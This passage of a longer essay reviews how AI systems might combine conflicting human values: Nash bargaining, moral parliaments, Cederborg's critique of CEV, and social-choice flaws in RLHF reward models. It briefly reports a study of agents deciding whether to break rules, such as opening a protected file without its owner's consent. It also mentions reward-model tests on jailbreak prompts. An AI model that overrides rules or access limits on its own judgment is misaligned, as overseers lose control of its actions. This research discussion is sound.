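| Proposal 3 | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | **132,651** |

Participants chose the "best compromise". Some saw a bar chart whose area represented the sum, some saw three-dimensional boxes whose volume represented the product, and others saw both or neither. Each condition had 102 participants. Random guessing would give 33%:

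| Chart | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose the shared proposal when both rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |

The product won in every condition. Its lead was largest with the area chart, even though that chart should have helped the sum. The product also beat a rule based only on the worst-off group and a version of the sum with a penalty for inequality. The results without a chart are harder to interpret, because most of those participants did not pick the proposal that both rules recommended.

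This is good evidence that people dislike compromises that leave one group with almost nothing. It is weaker evidence for bargaining, because nobody negotiated or had a fallback, and the word "compromise" may have steered participants away from lopsided proposals. The experiment also measured gains in dollars, minutes, days and years, not in utility. A utilitarian could therefore choose the proposal with the largest product of gains if each extra dollar or minute matters less than the one before, since maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms.

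The two rules gave different answers in 1,521 of 98,694 cases (about 1.5%) from Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset of values that bear on moral dilemmas, and in 89 of 12,600 cases (about 0.7%) from the Moral Machine study of self-driving cars. When Moore and colleagues drew the outcomes at random from 1 to 101, the answers differed in 17% of cases.

Moore and colleagues also gave the task to language models that are now long out of date, using written descriptions of the calculations instead of charts. Answers from a June 2023 version of GPT-4 favoured the product even more strongly than people's did. But in the scenarios with outcomes of 1, 51 or 101 where both rules agreed, it beat chance only when given a description of the product calculation. Claude 3 did about as well, and smaller models were closer to chance.

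In a follow-up, *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) treat the Nash product as an ideal that an AI should approximate when a full negotiation would take too many resources. They tested four newer models on 240 cases an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner can't be reached. Models told to follow rules did well on easy cases but often failed when breaking a rule would benefit everyone. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly perfect on both kinds of case, but they wrote the longest answers. When the models themselves chose between the two methods, they kept much of the accuracy while using fewer resources.

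The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, and for the hard cases they used the answers that a simulated negotiation should reach. The test therefore shows that models can follow this kind of reasoning, but not that the reasoning leads to the right answers. The researchers also did not compare the product with the sum again in this test.

Training a model to imitate human negotiators seems a poor substitute, because people fix on the first offer and settle early. According to *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026), widely used models trained on a standard set of human negotiations captured almost none of the available joint gain.

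### Trading across moral views

Bargainers can often do better by settling several issues together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who finds two moral theories equally plausible. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to spend $1 million on preventing human extinction or on helping local homeless people. One theory slightly favours the killing and strongly favours preventing extinction. The other strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless.

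If Jenny applies Nash's rule to each decision separately, she tosses a coin twice. If she applies it to both together, she follows each theory on the decision to which it gives more weight. She lets the two die and spends the money on preventing extinction. This pair of choices scores 9 under both theories, on a scale from −10 to 10.

This is also a problem for the rule, because its result depends on which decisions Jenny considers together, and nobody can consider every decision at once. Adding up values avoids the problem if the issues are independent. In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred adding up values, but in the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call the choice an open question.

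People can also find new trades by learning more about what they value. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) analyses two people who split something evenly, so each gets half of what they want. If they then discover that it has two parts, and that one of them cares only about the first and the other only about the second, both can have everything they want.

Philosophers call it *moral trade* when people exchange concessions because of their moral views. In *Moral Trade*, Ord defines it as an exchange after which both sides think the world is better or that they have met their moral obligations more fully. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc (2025) argues that even opponents and defenders of abortion could find such trades.

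Moorhouse and MacAskill, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), expect the possible gains from compromise to be enormous if people with advanced AI can settle space. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, while a few want as much total happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they want. Groups could also share resources. If one group values bliss and another wisdom, they could create a society whose members have both. AI might make these deals easier to find and enforce.

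The gains are much smaller if both sides always want more resources and have very particular uses for them. Two people who both value worship but serve different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Nash bargaining might satisfy many people today with modest amounts of ordinary goods, but once they are extremely rich, they may want every additional galaxy as much as the last, which would make it harder to satisfy everyone.

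Threats could undo the benefits of bargaining. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been there, whereas after an ordinary trade he would think it better.

If Alice carries out her threat, the damage can be out of proportion to the resources she uses, because on many moral views bad things outweigh good ones of similar size or take fewer resources to produce. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that if people devote even a small share of future resources to carrying out threats, most of the future's value could be lost. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

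Laws against extortion would help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure all sides would accept them, since those who gain from threats would have to stop making them. Majority rule isn't a reliable remedy either, because a majority can ban something a minority values above everything else, even if the majority cares little about it.

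## A parliament of delegates, and preferences about other people

One possible disagreement point for a bargain is a *random dictator*, where a lottery picks one party and the group does whatever that party likes best. The parliamentary model includes this fallback. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) sketched the model for one person who doesn't know which moral theory is right. Yudkowsky later borrowed it for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), with people in place of theories.

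### How the parliament works

Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how probable the person finds it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Bostrom imagines someone who assigns 10% probability to utilitarianism and 90% to egoism. The egoists would win most votes, but the utilitarians could concede nearly everything in return for getting their way on the one or two issues they care about most. The person might then donate part of her income to research on preventing human extinction and otherwise live selfishly.

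In an ordinary vote, 90 egoists have no reason to offer 10 utilitarians anything. Bostrom's solution is to have the delegates act as if a lottery will settle each vote, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, so the person never acts on an unpopular option that won by chance. Bostrom called the model a metaphor and thought it left a good deal open.

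*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) adds detail on how delegates can bargain. They can trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, propose new options, or promise to back a compromise. If ten delegates in a hundred back an option, the other ninety see a 10% chance of an outcome they may hate, so they have reason to bargain for those ten votes.

Their example is Kira, who is choosing dinner with a parliament of 100:

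| | Human welfare (40 delegates) | Vertebrate welfare (30) | Animal welfare (10) | No pork (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Linguine with clams | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Lentil curry | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

If Kira followed her most probable theory, she would eat the pie, which she would enjoy most. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would have the linguine. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it, though they admit the example doesn't give enough information to be sure. The delegates seem nearly as likely to agree on the linguine, since only ten strongly object to it. The result depends on how much the other ninety would give up to please those ten.

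In the region, Ana, Ben and Chloe have one delegate each:

| | Ana and Ben each get | Chloe gets |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland (majority vote, no bargaining) | 10 | 0 |
| Random dictator | 6.7 | 10 |
| Mixed plan | 8 | 10 |

The random dictator picks farmland two times in three and wilderness one time in three. Ana and Ben prefer the mixed plan to that gamble. Chloe, who would get nothing in a plain majority vote, is exactly indifferent, so all three can accept the plan. A small concession, such as adding a 5% chance of wilderness, would make Chloe prefer the deal. She would then get 11, and Ana and Ben would still get 7.6 each.

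But the delegates must be able to make binding promises. If Ana's and Ben's delegates vote for the mixed plan, Chloe's does better in the imagined lottery by voting for wilderness instead, which is worth 16.7 to her. Ana's and Ben's delegates have the same kind of incentive to defect.

The delegates also have to keep believing that a lottery will decide the vote. If talks broke down, the real result would be farmland, and if Ana's delegate knew this, she would offer Chloe's nothing. Newberry and Ord say that members of a real parliament would eventually notice the deception, but that we can stipulate that members of an imaginary one don't. That is harder in CEV, which asks what people would want if they knew everything the AI knows, so the designers would have to make an exception for the voting rule.

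### Protection against extremes

A theory doesn't get more delegates if it implies that every decision is a matter of life and death. Newberry and Ord see this as protection against fanaticism, in which a theory with a tiny probability dominates a weighted sum because its stakes are enormous. They also expect that the incentive to compromise will discourage delegates from voting for extreme options.

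They also argue that a parliament can find compromises that a weighted sum misses. Suppose two theories have 50 delegates each, and each theory rates its own favourite option at 10 and the other's at 0. If a compromise is worth 6 to both, the delegates will take it, since the lottery between the two favourites is worth only 5. A weighted sum will choose it only if neither theory has more than 60% of the weight. But if the compromise is worth 4 to both, a weighted sum never chooses it, and delegates who maximise expected utility also prefer the lottery. The parliament's advantage is therefore smaller than it looks, unless the delegates dislike risk.

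Newberry and Ord worry mainly about how much the parliament should decide at once. If it votes separately on each pair of options, it can fall into Condorcet's cycle. Separate votes can also produce a series of decisions that is worse, according to every theory, than some other series. A single vote on everything the person will ever do avoids both problems, but nobody could work out which option would win.

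### Delegates who want others to suffer

When Yudkowsky carried the model over to CEV, he wanted to show that a few people who care intensely about animals could protect them without taking control of the AI. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed that the same mechanism rewards people who care intensely about hurting others. He assumes that every person has a delegate who represents them perfectly, and that the delegates hold a single vote on which successor AI to build. The argument then goes like this:

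1. A few fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt them as much as it can. They aren't bluffing. They think heretics deserve it.
2. Every delegate acts as if a lottery will settle the vote, so each vote for the maximum punishment seems to carry some chance of bringing it about.
3. The fanatics would give up that small chance in return for the near-certainty of a lesser punishment.
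4. The heretics' delegates can remove the chance only by voting for the lesser punishment themselves. They do so if it seems better than the gamble.
5. The lesser punishment now has nearly all the votes, and it wins.

The lesser punishment can be appalling, provided that the AI could devise something far worse.

In his reply on Arbital, Yudkowsky put the argument into numbers. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. If the best future is worth 1 and an empty one is worth 0, a member of the majority who faces a random dictator expects

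0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

She would be better off surrendering the whole future to the 1% in return for an outcome worth 0.

The calculation shows how far the 1% could push the majority, which isn't necessarily where the two sides would settle. Suppose the hostile group would be just as happy with all the world's resources, to use harmlessly, as with everyone else's suffering. Nash's product rule, with equal weight for each person, then divides the resources like this:

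| How many times as bad hell is | What a majority member expects without a deal | Most the 1% could demand | What the 1% get under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 100 | −0.01 | Everything | 2% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | Everything, and some suffering | 11% |
| 10,000 | −99.01 | Everything, and some suffering | Everything |

So with Yudkowsky's figures, the 1% might get only twice their proportional share. But the amount they get grows with the harm they would like to do, and a superintelligence could probably think of terrible harms. If they wanted only suffering and wouldn't accept resources instead, the majority couldn't satisfy them so easily.

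The proposal had been public since 2016. Yudkowsky accepted the objection, calling it "more-than-sufficient reason not to start from random-dictator as a negotiation baseline". He added that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

A reviewer of Cederborg's post thought a smaller case would have been clearer, such as one involving cake, spanking and five people, one of them a sadist. For a smaller case, we can use the region example by adding a fourth resident, Dan, who would most like to see the other three miserable. His favourite plan is to poison the river, which is worth −60 to each of them. If a randomly chosen resident decides, Ana and Ben now expect −10 each and Chloe expects −7.5. All three would rather give Dan the whole region and get nothing themselves.

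A rule against threats would stop Chloe when she threatens to salt her neighbours' fields, because she gains nothing from carrying out the threat. The rule wouldn't stop Dan, who is honestly reporting what he wants rather than threatening anyone.

Cederborg reverses Yudkowsky's example using two animal rights activists. Todd opposes all suffering. Jeff says he does too, but he assumes that everyone would protect animals if they were better informed. When he learns that well-informed people would still eat meat, he wants them punished for it. Nobody could tell the two men apart in a debate today, but one person like Jeff would have more influence in the parliament than many people like Todd.

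### How common would such people be?

Several commenters on Cederborg's post doubted that hostile delegates would matter in practice. One guessed that no human would still want eternal torture after proper reflection. The commenter also thought that true fanatics are rare, and that future minds might feel happiness as intensely as suffering, which would make hell less bad relative to heaven.

Each of these would help. In Yudkowsky's calculation, the majority's expected value falls below zero when the hostile share of the population exceeds 1/(1 + *h*), where *h* is how many times as bad hell is as the alternative is good. That threshold is half the population if *h* is 1, just under 1% if *h* is 100, and about one person in a million if *h* is a million. Cederborg replied that the advantage always goes to whoever is most determined to hurt others, however few such people remain after reflection.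 That is correct, but it leaves open how large the advantage will be.

Another commenter compared the argument to Pascal's mugging, in which someone extracts money by promising an absurdly large reward or threatening an absurdly large harm. If there is a limit to how bad any outcome can be for a person, the maximum punishment can't be much worse than a lesser but still horrific punishment, and the heretics won't accept the lesser one to avoid a small chance of the maximum. Cederborg conceded this for utilities where the two punishments are about equally bad, but he didn't think such utilities were reasonable. He added that one fanatic in a hundred, or even in a thousand, isn't the tiny probability that Pascal's mugging relies on.

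A limit on how bad an outcome can count restrains the fanatics only if it is tight. If no outcome can count as more than 10 times as bad as the best outcome is good, the 1% can demand at most 11% of the resources. Someone would have to choose that limit, and a victim of torture might reasonably say it was too low.

### Ignoring hostile preferences

Under Cederborg's own remedy, the AI would count a preference about Steve only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve approves of the AI counting it. The same rule protects everyone else whose values the AI combines. Dan's wish to see Ana miserable fails both tests, so his delegate can no longer use it in bargaining. The rule doesn't affect the dispute over farmland and wilderness, because those preferences are about land rather than other people.

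The filter also discards some preferences that many people would want to keep. If Ben is outraged that a stranger's murderer has gone free, the filter discards his wish to see the man punished, because the wish isn't concern for the murderer, who presumably doesn't approve of it. It also discards a wish that nobody should be a thousand times richer than their neighbours when that wish is applied to a billionaire. The AI could still lock up violent people because their potential victims don't want to be attacked, but it would have to ignore everyone else's views about justice.

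Concern for someone's well-being can also be interpreted in different ways. A zealot may sincerely believe that pain in this life will save Ben's soul. Cederborg says that any common-sense reading of the terms would remove the threat of the maximum punishment. That seems right for people who simply hate heretics, but is less clear for people who torment others out of love. If the AI decides that they mean well, the rule doesn't require Ben's approval.

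A more serious gap is that the filter removes hatred from the bargaining but leaves disastrous wishes that aren't about other people. Suppose Dan bears no grudges but loves the colour of a poisonous dye and wants the river full of it. His plan is still worth −60 to each of the others, so the random-dictator fallback still gives him the same power over them. Yudkowsky's Arbital description of dangerous delegates explicitly includes people whose wishes only happen to be terrible for everyone else.

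The AI could go further and ignore all preferences about other people. That would deal with both fanatics and meddlers, but it would also exclude people's wishes for strangers to have basic rights, parents' wishes for their children to flourish, and most people's views about how society should work. Chloe might want the wilderness partly so that other people's grandchildren can see herons, and the AI would have to separate that part of her wish from the rest.

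A middle course is to remove only preferences for other people's suffering. The AI might still allow punishment that deters crime, or retribution that a victim asks for, while ignoring wishes for punishment as a matter of abstract justice. But it is hard to tell which preferences to remove. If Ana wants the grandest house in the valley, she wants everyone else's house to be less grand. She ranks the outcomes the same way whether we call this ambition or a wish to keep others down.

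### Changing the fallback

If the random dictator causes the trouble, the natural step is to replace it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree, so a designer can only look for a fallback that gives satisfactory results. The same is true when imaginary delegates represent real people.

Dropping the pretence of a lottery would bring back ordinary majority rule. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg considers a majority of 51% who agree about everything and think it would be mildly nice if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Any rule that always picks an option that beats every other in a one-on-one vote would grant their wish. A human majority that persecuted half the population would usually risk starting a civil war, but a sufficiently powerful AI could do it for them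 at no risk.

Another fallback gives each party its own worst outcome, but this makes things worse, because the majority would then start from a certainty of hell instead of a 1% chance. Looking only at the Pareto frontier excluded the unwanted reservoir, but it doesn't exclude hell, because some party prefers hell to every other outcome.

A fallback in which the AI does nothing looks more promising. Dan gains no advantage from what he would do if he ruled the region, and the others don't have to give anything up to stop him. But this fallback favours whoever is strongest without the AI, which may be Dan if he owns the river. Diffractor, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, offers some "kinder fallback points" that depend less on threats, and treats the problem as open.

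A designer might instead keep the random dictator but let delegates vote only for options that leave nobody worse off. Cederborg replies that in a population of billions, everything the AI could do, including doing nothing, makes things worse for somebody, so no options would be left. In the region, for example, any plan that makes Ana, Ben and Chloe happier makes Dan unhappier, so the rule gives him a veto over it.

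A commenter on the 2023 post proposed forbidding any outcome that contains a person who doesn't consent to being there. That rule would protect Ana from Dan, but Cederborg objected that it still gives her no say over which wishes about her the AI adopts. The fanatics in his example would regard any world that spared the heretics as a moral outrage, even if the AI erased all the fanatics' memories of them.

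### Does any AI that serves a group endanger individuals?

Cederborg draws a much broader conclusion from these failures, about any AI that does what a group wants. He calls this a "Group AI", and the term covers every version of CEV. Such an AI will adopt preferences about Steve, an ordinary member of the group, and Steve will have almost no influence over them because billions of other people outweigh him. A very capable AI will also find ways around most obstacles, so Steve's safety depends mainly on which preferences about him it adopts. Cederborg concludes in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that Steve should oppose any such project unless each person has meaningful influence over the preferences the AI adopts about them.

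He then argues that no Group AI can meet this condition. In his example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles, and everyone else wants him to become someone who doesn't. They agree on everything else, care about this equally strongly, and have no views about personal autonomy. The AI could change Dave without side effects. If it changes him, it has adopted a wish about Dave against Dave's will. If it leaves him alone, Cederborg says, it isn't doing what the group wants.

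This works as a point about definitions, but the example is persuasive because it leaves out something most people care about. Many people would object to an AI rewriting a man's personality just because they found his habits annoying. A group of such people would want the AI to leave Dave alone. But he would still depend on their goodwill, and Cederborg is right that goodwill is weaker protection than a rule.

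Cederborg also compares people in a group to cells in a body. If Gregg wants to upload his mind to a computer and let his body die, an AI that follows his wishes will kill all his cells, and nobody would take that as proof that the AI had misunderstood him. Similarly, what a group wants can be terrible for its members. The comparison helps counter the assumption that "humanity" already has a will of its own and would object if designers described that will wrongly. But it is also misleading, because Gregg's cells have no wishes that could affect his decision, whereas a group's decision is built from its members' wishes, and nearly all members strongly wish not to suffer.

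For the same reason, if most people wish strangers well, even mildly, Steve has some grounds to expect an AI that combines their values to help rather than harm him. How strong those grounds are depends on how the AI combines values. In the parliament, a small hostile minority can outweigh a great deal of mild goodwill. If the AI instead adds up utilities after range normalisation, fanatics who make up 1% of the population can't overrule everybody else, and a majority with a slight taste for cruelty can't overrule the large minority it would ruin.

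But adding up gains and losses doesn't protect a person who is alone in losing. Suppose the AI could do something from which eight billion people would each gain a billionth of their range, while Dave would lose the whole of his. Their gains add up to 8 and his loss is 1, so the AI goes ahead. This example is the strongest argument for Cederborg's condition, and also a familiar argument for individual rights. A designer could keep a collective rule for shared matters such as the marsh and give each person a veto over what the AI does to them. What the veto covers matters more than whether the result still counts as a Group AI, since Ana could describe losing her farm as something the AI is doing to her.

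Cederborg considers two safeguards, letting designers correct the AI and giving an idealised person a final veto, and replies that either might fail. These safeguards could also accompany almost any goal, so they don't help anyone decide which goal to give the AI.

One commenter on the later post thought the discussion concerned AIs that nobody is likely to build first, because following instructions is an easier goal to give an AI and its builders would rather have it serve their own aims than everyone's. Cederborg answered that Yudkowsky's plan already starts with a limited AI of this kind and leaves CEV for later. The AI's owners might then ask it to work out what humanity wants. They would first have to tell it how to settle disagreements between people, including disagreements about how to settle disagreements.

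## What training on people's comparisons does with disagreement

Developers already combine conflicting values whenever they train a language model on people's judgments, usually without choosing a rule. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that developers tend to combine stakeholders' preferences implicitly or not at all. Developers face the same problem at an earlier stage when they ask the public to help write a model's principles.

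The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People read pairs of answers written by a model and pick the better one in each pair. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers, so that its scores predict people's choices. They then train the original model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

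### From many people's choices to one score

The usual formula for fitting the scores comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If *r*(*y*) is the score of answer *y*, the chance that a person prefers *y* to another answer *z* is

P(*y* over *z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer one point ahead has a 73% chance, and an answer three points ahead has a 95% chance. Developers set the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

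Each training record holds a question, the answer someone chose and the answer they rejected. It leaves out who made the choice, so two people who disagree look the same as one person who can't decide. If 60% of people prefer *y* and 40% prefer *z*, the best fit scores *y* 0.41 points above *z*, as if everyone had the same slight preference. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method treats conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a common truth.

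The record also leaves out how strongly each person preferred their choice. Chloe prefers wilderness to farmland by 30 points, and Ana prefers farmland to the mixed plan by 2, but their choices produce the same kind of entry.

Suppose developers show Ana, Ben and Chloe every pair of plans many times, and each always chooses the plan they prefer. Farmland beats each of the other plans in two-thirds of comparisons, and the mixed plan beats wilderness in two-thirds. The best-fitting scores are 0.47 for farmland, 0 for the mixed plan and −0.47 for wilderness. An AI that maximises this score chooses farmland, and would still do so if Chloe valued wilderness at 3,000.

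### Majority votes, the Borda count and Arrow's theorem

Two old voting rules give the same answer. In majority votes between pairs of plans, farmland beats both of the others by two votes to one. The *Borda count*, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, gives a plan one point for every plan that a voter ranks below it:

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
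| P: all farmland | 2 | 2 | 0 | **4** |
| Q: mixed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| R: all wilderness | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Both rules use only rankings, so neither can take account of how much Chloe cares.

The two rules can disagree when there are more options. Suppose the AI also lists two versions of the mixed plan with uglier fences, which everyone ranks just below the original. Farmland now gets 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 points, and the original mixed plan gets 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. The mixed plan wins the Borda count, although nobody has changed how they rank the original plans and farmland would still beat every other plan in a head-to-head majority vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that RLHF can likewise miss an option that beats every other one head-to-head.

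Changing the voting rule can't remove every such defect. By Arrow's theorem, any rule based on rankings alone must fail at least one of his five demands when there are three or more options. Majority voting sometimes fails to produce a consistent ranking, as in Condorcet's cycle. The Borda count always produces one, but its ranking of two options can depend on a third, as in the example of the ugly fences. A reward model gives every answer a number, so its ranking can't go in circles either, and so it must break another of Arrow's demands for some sets of rankings.

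The theorem doesn't say that a rule must fail every time. The three residents' majority votes, for example, produce a perfectly consistent ranking.

### Why pooled training resembles a Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that fitting one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's choices ranks answers by their Borda count. They assumed that developers have unlimited data, pick pairs uniformly at random and can give each answer any score. They used the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's data, such as who is choosing.

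The proof relies on the fact that, in the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. In the region, the fitted scores imply that farmland beats the mixed plan 61% of the time and beats wilderness 72% of the time. Both figures are wrong, but their average matches farmland's actual average win rate of two-thirds. Because a higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate, the scores rank the answers by their actual win rates. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already published the underlying identity in a 1929 paper on tournament results.

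If developers don't pick pairs uniformly, an answer's score depends on which other answers it was compared with. This matters for language models, which tend to write the same answer many times in slightly different words. Halpern and colleagues explain that the number of near-copies can change the scores of other answers, as the ugly fences did. One remedy is to give each answer less weight when many others are close to it, but this requires someone to define "close".

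Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The developers train the chatbot on users' choices, so it mentions the grants less often. Most users gain a little, while the few who need the grants lose a lot.

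One argument for the Borda count is that it favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves and everyone else hates. Critics reply that it rewards bland answers.

### When hesitation reveals strength

Real people don't always choose the option they like better, and they hesitate more when two options are close. Their hesitation gives the reward model some indirect information about how much they care. Suppose each resident's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own points multiplied by a constant. The larger the constant, the more reliably they choose the better plan:

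| Chance of choosing a plan that is one point better | Farmland's average win rate | Mixed | Wilderness | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | Farmland |
| 73% | 62.7% | 54.0% | 33.3% | Farmland |
| 52.5% | 48.0% | 52.2% | 49.9% | Mixed plan |
| 50.2% | 49.3% | 50.1% | 50.6% | Wilderness |

When people choose very decisively, each of Chloe's strong preferences counts for at most one vote. When they hesitate a lot, the chance of choosing a plan rises almost in proportion to its advantage in utility. The Borda count then gives nearly the same ranking as adding up the utilities, and wilderness wins.

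The residents have the same values in every row, so pooled training can lead to any of the three plans depending on how consistently people answer. The calculation also assumes that a one-point difference between plans makes Ana and Chloe equally decisive. If Ana is a more decisive person, she has more influence than her preferences justify.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled training ranks options by their true average utility if people's differences act like random noise that is independent for each option and has the same distribution for all of them. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because opinions about the grants vary far more than opinions about most advice. The researchers also prove that no method can recover the ranking by average utility in every case from comparisons alone.

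The researchers tested the effect of hidden context on a dataset in which some people had been told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, much like two groups with different values. They then gave reward models pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness choices preferred the harmful answer in 52% of pairs, one trained only on the harmlessness choices in 4%, and one trained on both in 25%.

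To fix this, they trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer and judged each answer by the low end of its range. This reduced the rate to 13%, while accuracy in predicting which answers people found helpful fell from 68% to 66%. An answer that one group strongly dislikes then scores badly no matter how much other groups like it. That makes sense for instructions on making a weapon, but it would also suppress an honest answer that one group finds offensive.

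Pooled training also gives people a reason to lie. If Chloe pretends to like the mixed plan best, its Borda count rises to 4 and it ties with farmland, the outcome she likes least.

### Rejecting what everyone prefers

The Borda count never ranks an option above one that everyone prefers to it, but a real reward model can. A reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it calculates scores from features of the answers and can't give every possible answer its own independent score. Changing one feature's weight therefore changes the scores of many answers at once.

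Suppose a larger region has 40 farmers and 60 birdwatchers. Each farmer gains 3 points from an extra farm and loses 1 from an extra pond, while each birdwatcher gains 3 from a pond and loses 1 from a farm. Everyone would gain 2 points from a plan that adds one farm and one pond.

Suppose developers collect nearly all their comparisons from two kinds of pair. In one, the plans differ by one farm, and 40% of people choose the plan with the extra farm. In the other, the plans differ by ten ponds, and 60% choose the plan with more ponds. If the score is a simple sum over features, the best fit is about −0.41 for each farm and +0.04 for each pond. The reward model therefore gives one extra farm and one extra pond a combined score of −0.37, although everyone wants the combination.

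In this example, developers could solve the problem by asking about the right pairs. But *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that the failure can occur even when everyone has ranked every option. For reward models that add up fixed features with adjustable weights, as in the example, every common fitting method, including Bradley–Terry, violates the Pareto condition in some cases.

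The fitted scores can also give a different ranking from majority votes, even when the majority ranking is consistent and the reward model could reproduce it. The theorem doesn't show how often either failure happens in practice. Halpern and colleagues report that later work found the Pareto failure in more complicated reward models too.

A natural fix is to fit the reward model to the majority's choice in each pair. Ge and colleagues showed that this can guarantee agreement with a consistent majority ranking, but that any rule of this kind must sometimes violate the Pareto condition. They then designed a rule that meets both conditions by treating unanimous preferences as fixed constraints and favouring options that win many majority votes. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) achieves the same with linear programming, a standard optimisation technique.

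These repairs protect against absurd results, but they don't help Chloe. The residents' majority votes already give a consistent ranking, so a rule that follows it must put farmland first.

### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how far training on comparisons can fall short of the best achievable average utility. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of that best average to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people could get only half the average utility that was possible.

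They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with utilities multiplied by a number β. A higher β means more decisive people. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

however many people take part. Without the penalty for straying from the original model's behaviour, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this number:

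| β | Chance of choosing an answer that is better by a tenth of the scale | Best guarantee any method can give | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 73% | 5 | 25 |

The middle column reflects information that is missing from the data. In an example with β = 10, one person in 21 values answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while everybody else values A at 0 and the other answers at 0.01. The few who prefer A almost always choose it, and the rest reject it only 52.5% of the time because their preference is weak. A therefore wins half its comparisons, like every other answer. The data don't distinguish A from the other answers, even though its average utility is five times as high.

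For decisive people, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad as the best possible guarantee. The penalty for straying from the original model can make that worst case much worse. Suppose most people love answer C, but the original model almost never writes it and the penalty keeps it rare. Training can then only choose between A and B. If most comparisons paired A or B with C, each one's score shows how it does against C rather than against the other. A tiny group that loves B can give it the higher score, even though most people mildly like A and get nothing from B. Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

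These are worst cases constructed to defeat the method, so typical losses may be much smaller. The results also assume that utilities on the 0-to-1 scale are comparable between people.

### Playing answers against each other

*Nash learning from human feedback* replaces the single score with a model trained to predict which of any two answers people would prefer. Developers use this model to judge a game between two language models, in which each is trained to write the answer that people are predicted to prefer. Training aims for an equilibrium, where neither language model can do better by changing its answers.

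Nash learning handles majority cycles well. If three answers beat one another in a circle by equal margins, its equilibrium is to give each one a third of the time. Gölz and colleagues proved that it achieves the best possible guarantee for average utility, even with a penalty for differing from the original model.

Nash learning still picks farmland if the three residents always choose the plan they prefer, because farmland wins every majority vote. If they choose a plan that is one point better only 52.5% of the time, their choices form a cycle in which the mixed plan beats farmland with 54% of the choices, farmland beats wilderness with 50.3%, and wilderness beats the mixed plan by an even smaller margin. The equilibrium selects wilderness 93% of the time, whereas a reward model fitted to the same choices ranks the mixed plan first.

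Nash learning's choice has a higher total utility, 29.7 compared with 26. But Ana and Ben would usually get nothing, and they might reasonably ask why average utility should be the standard.

### Separate models for separate groups

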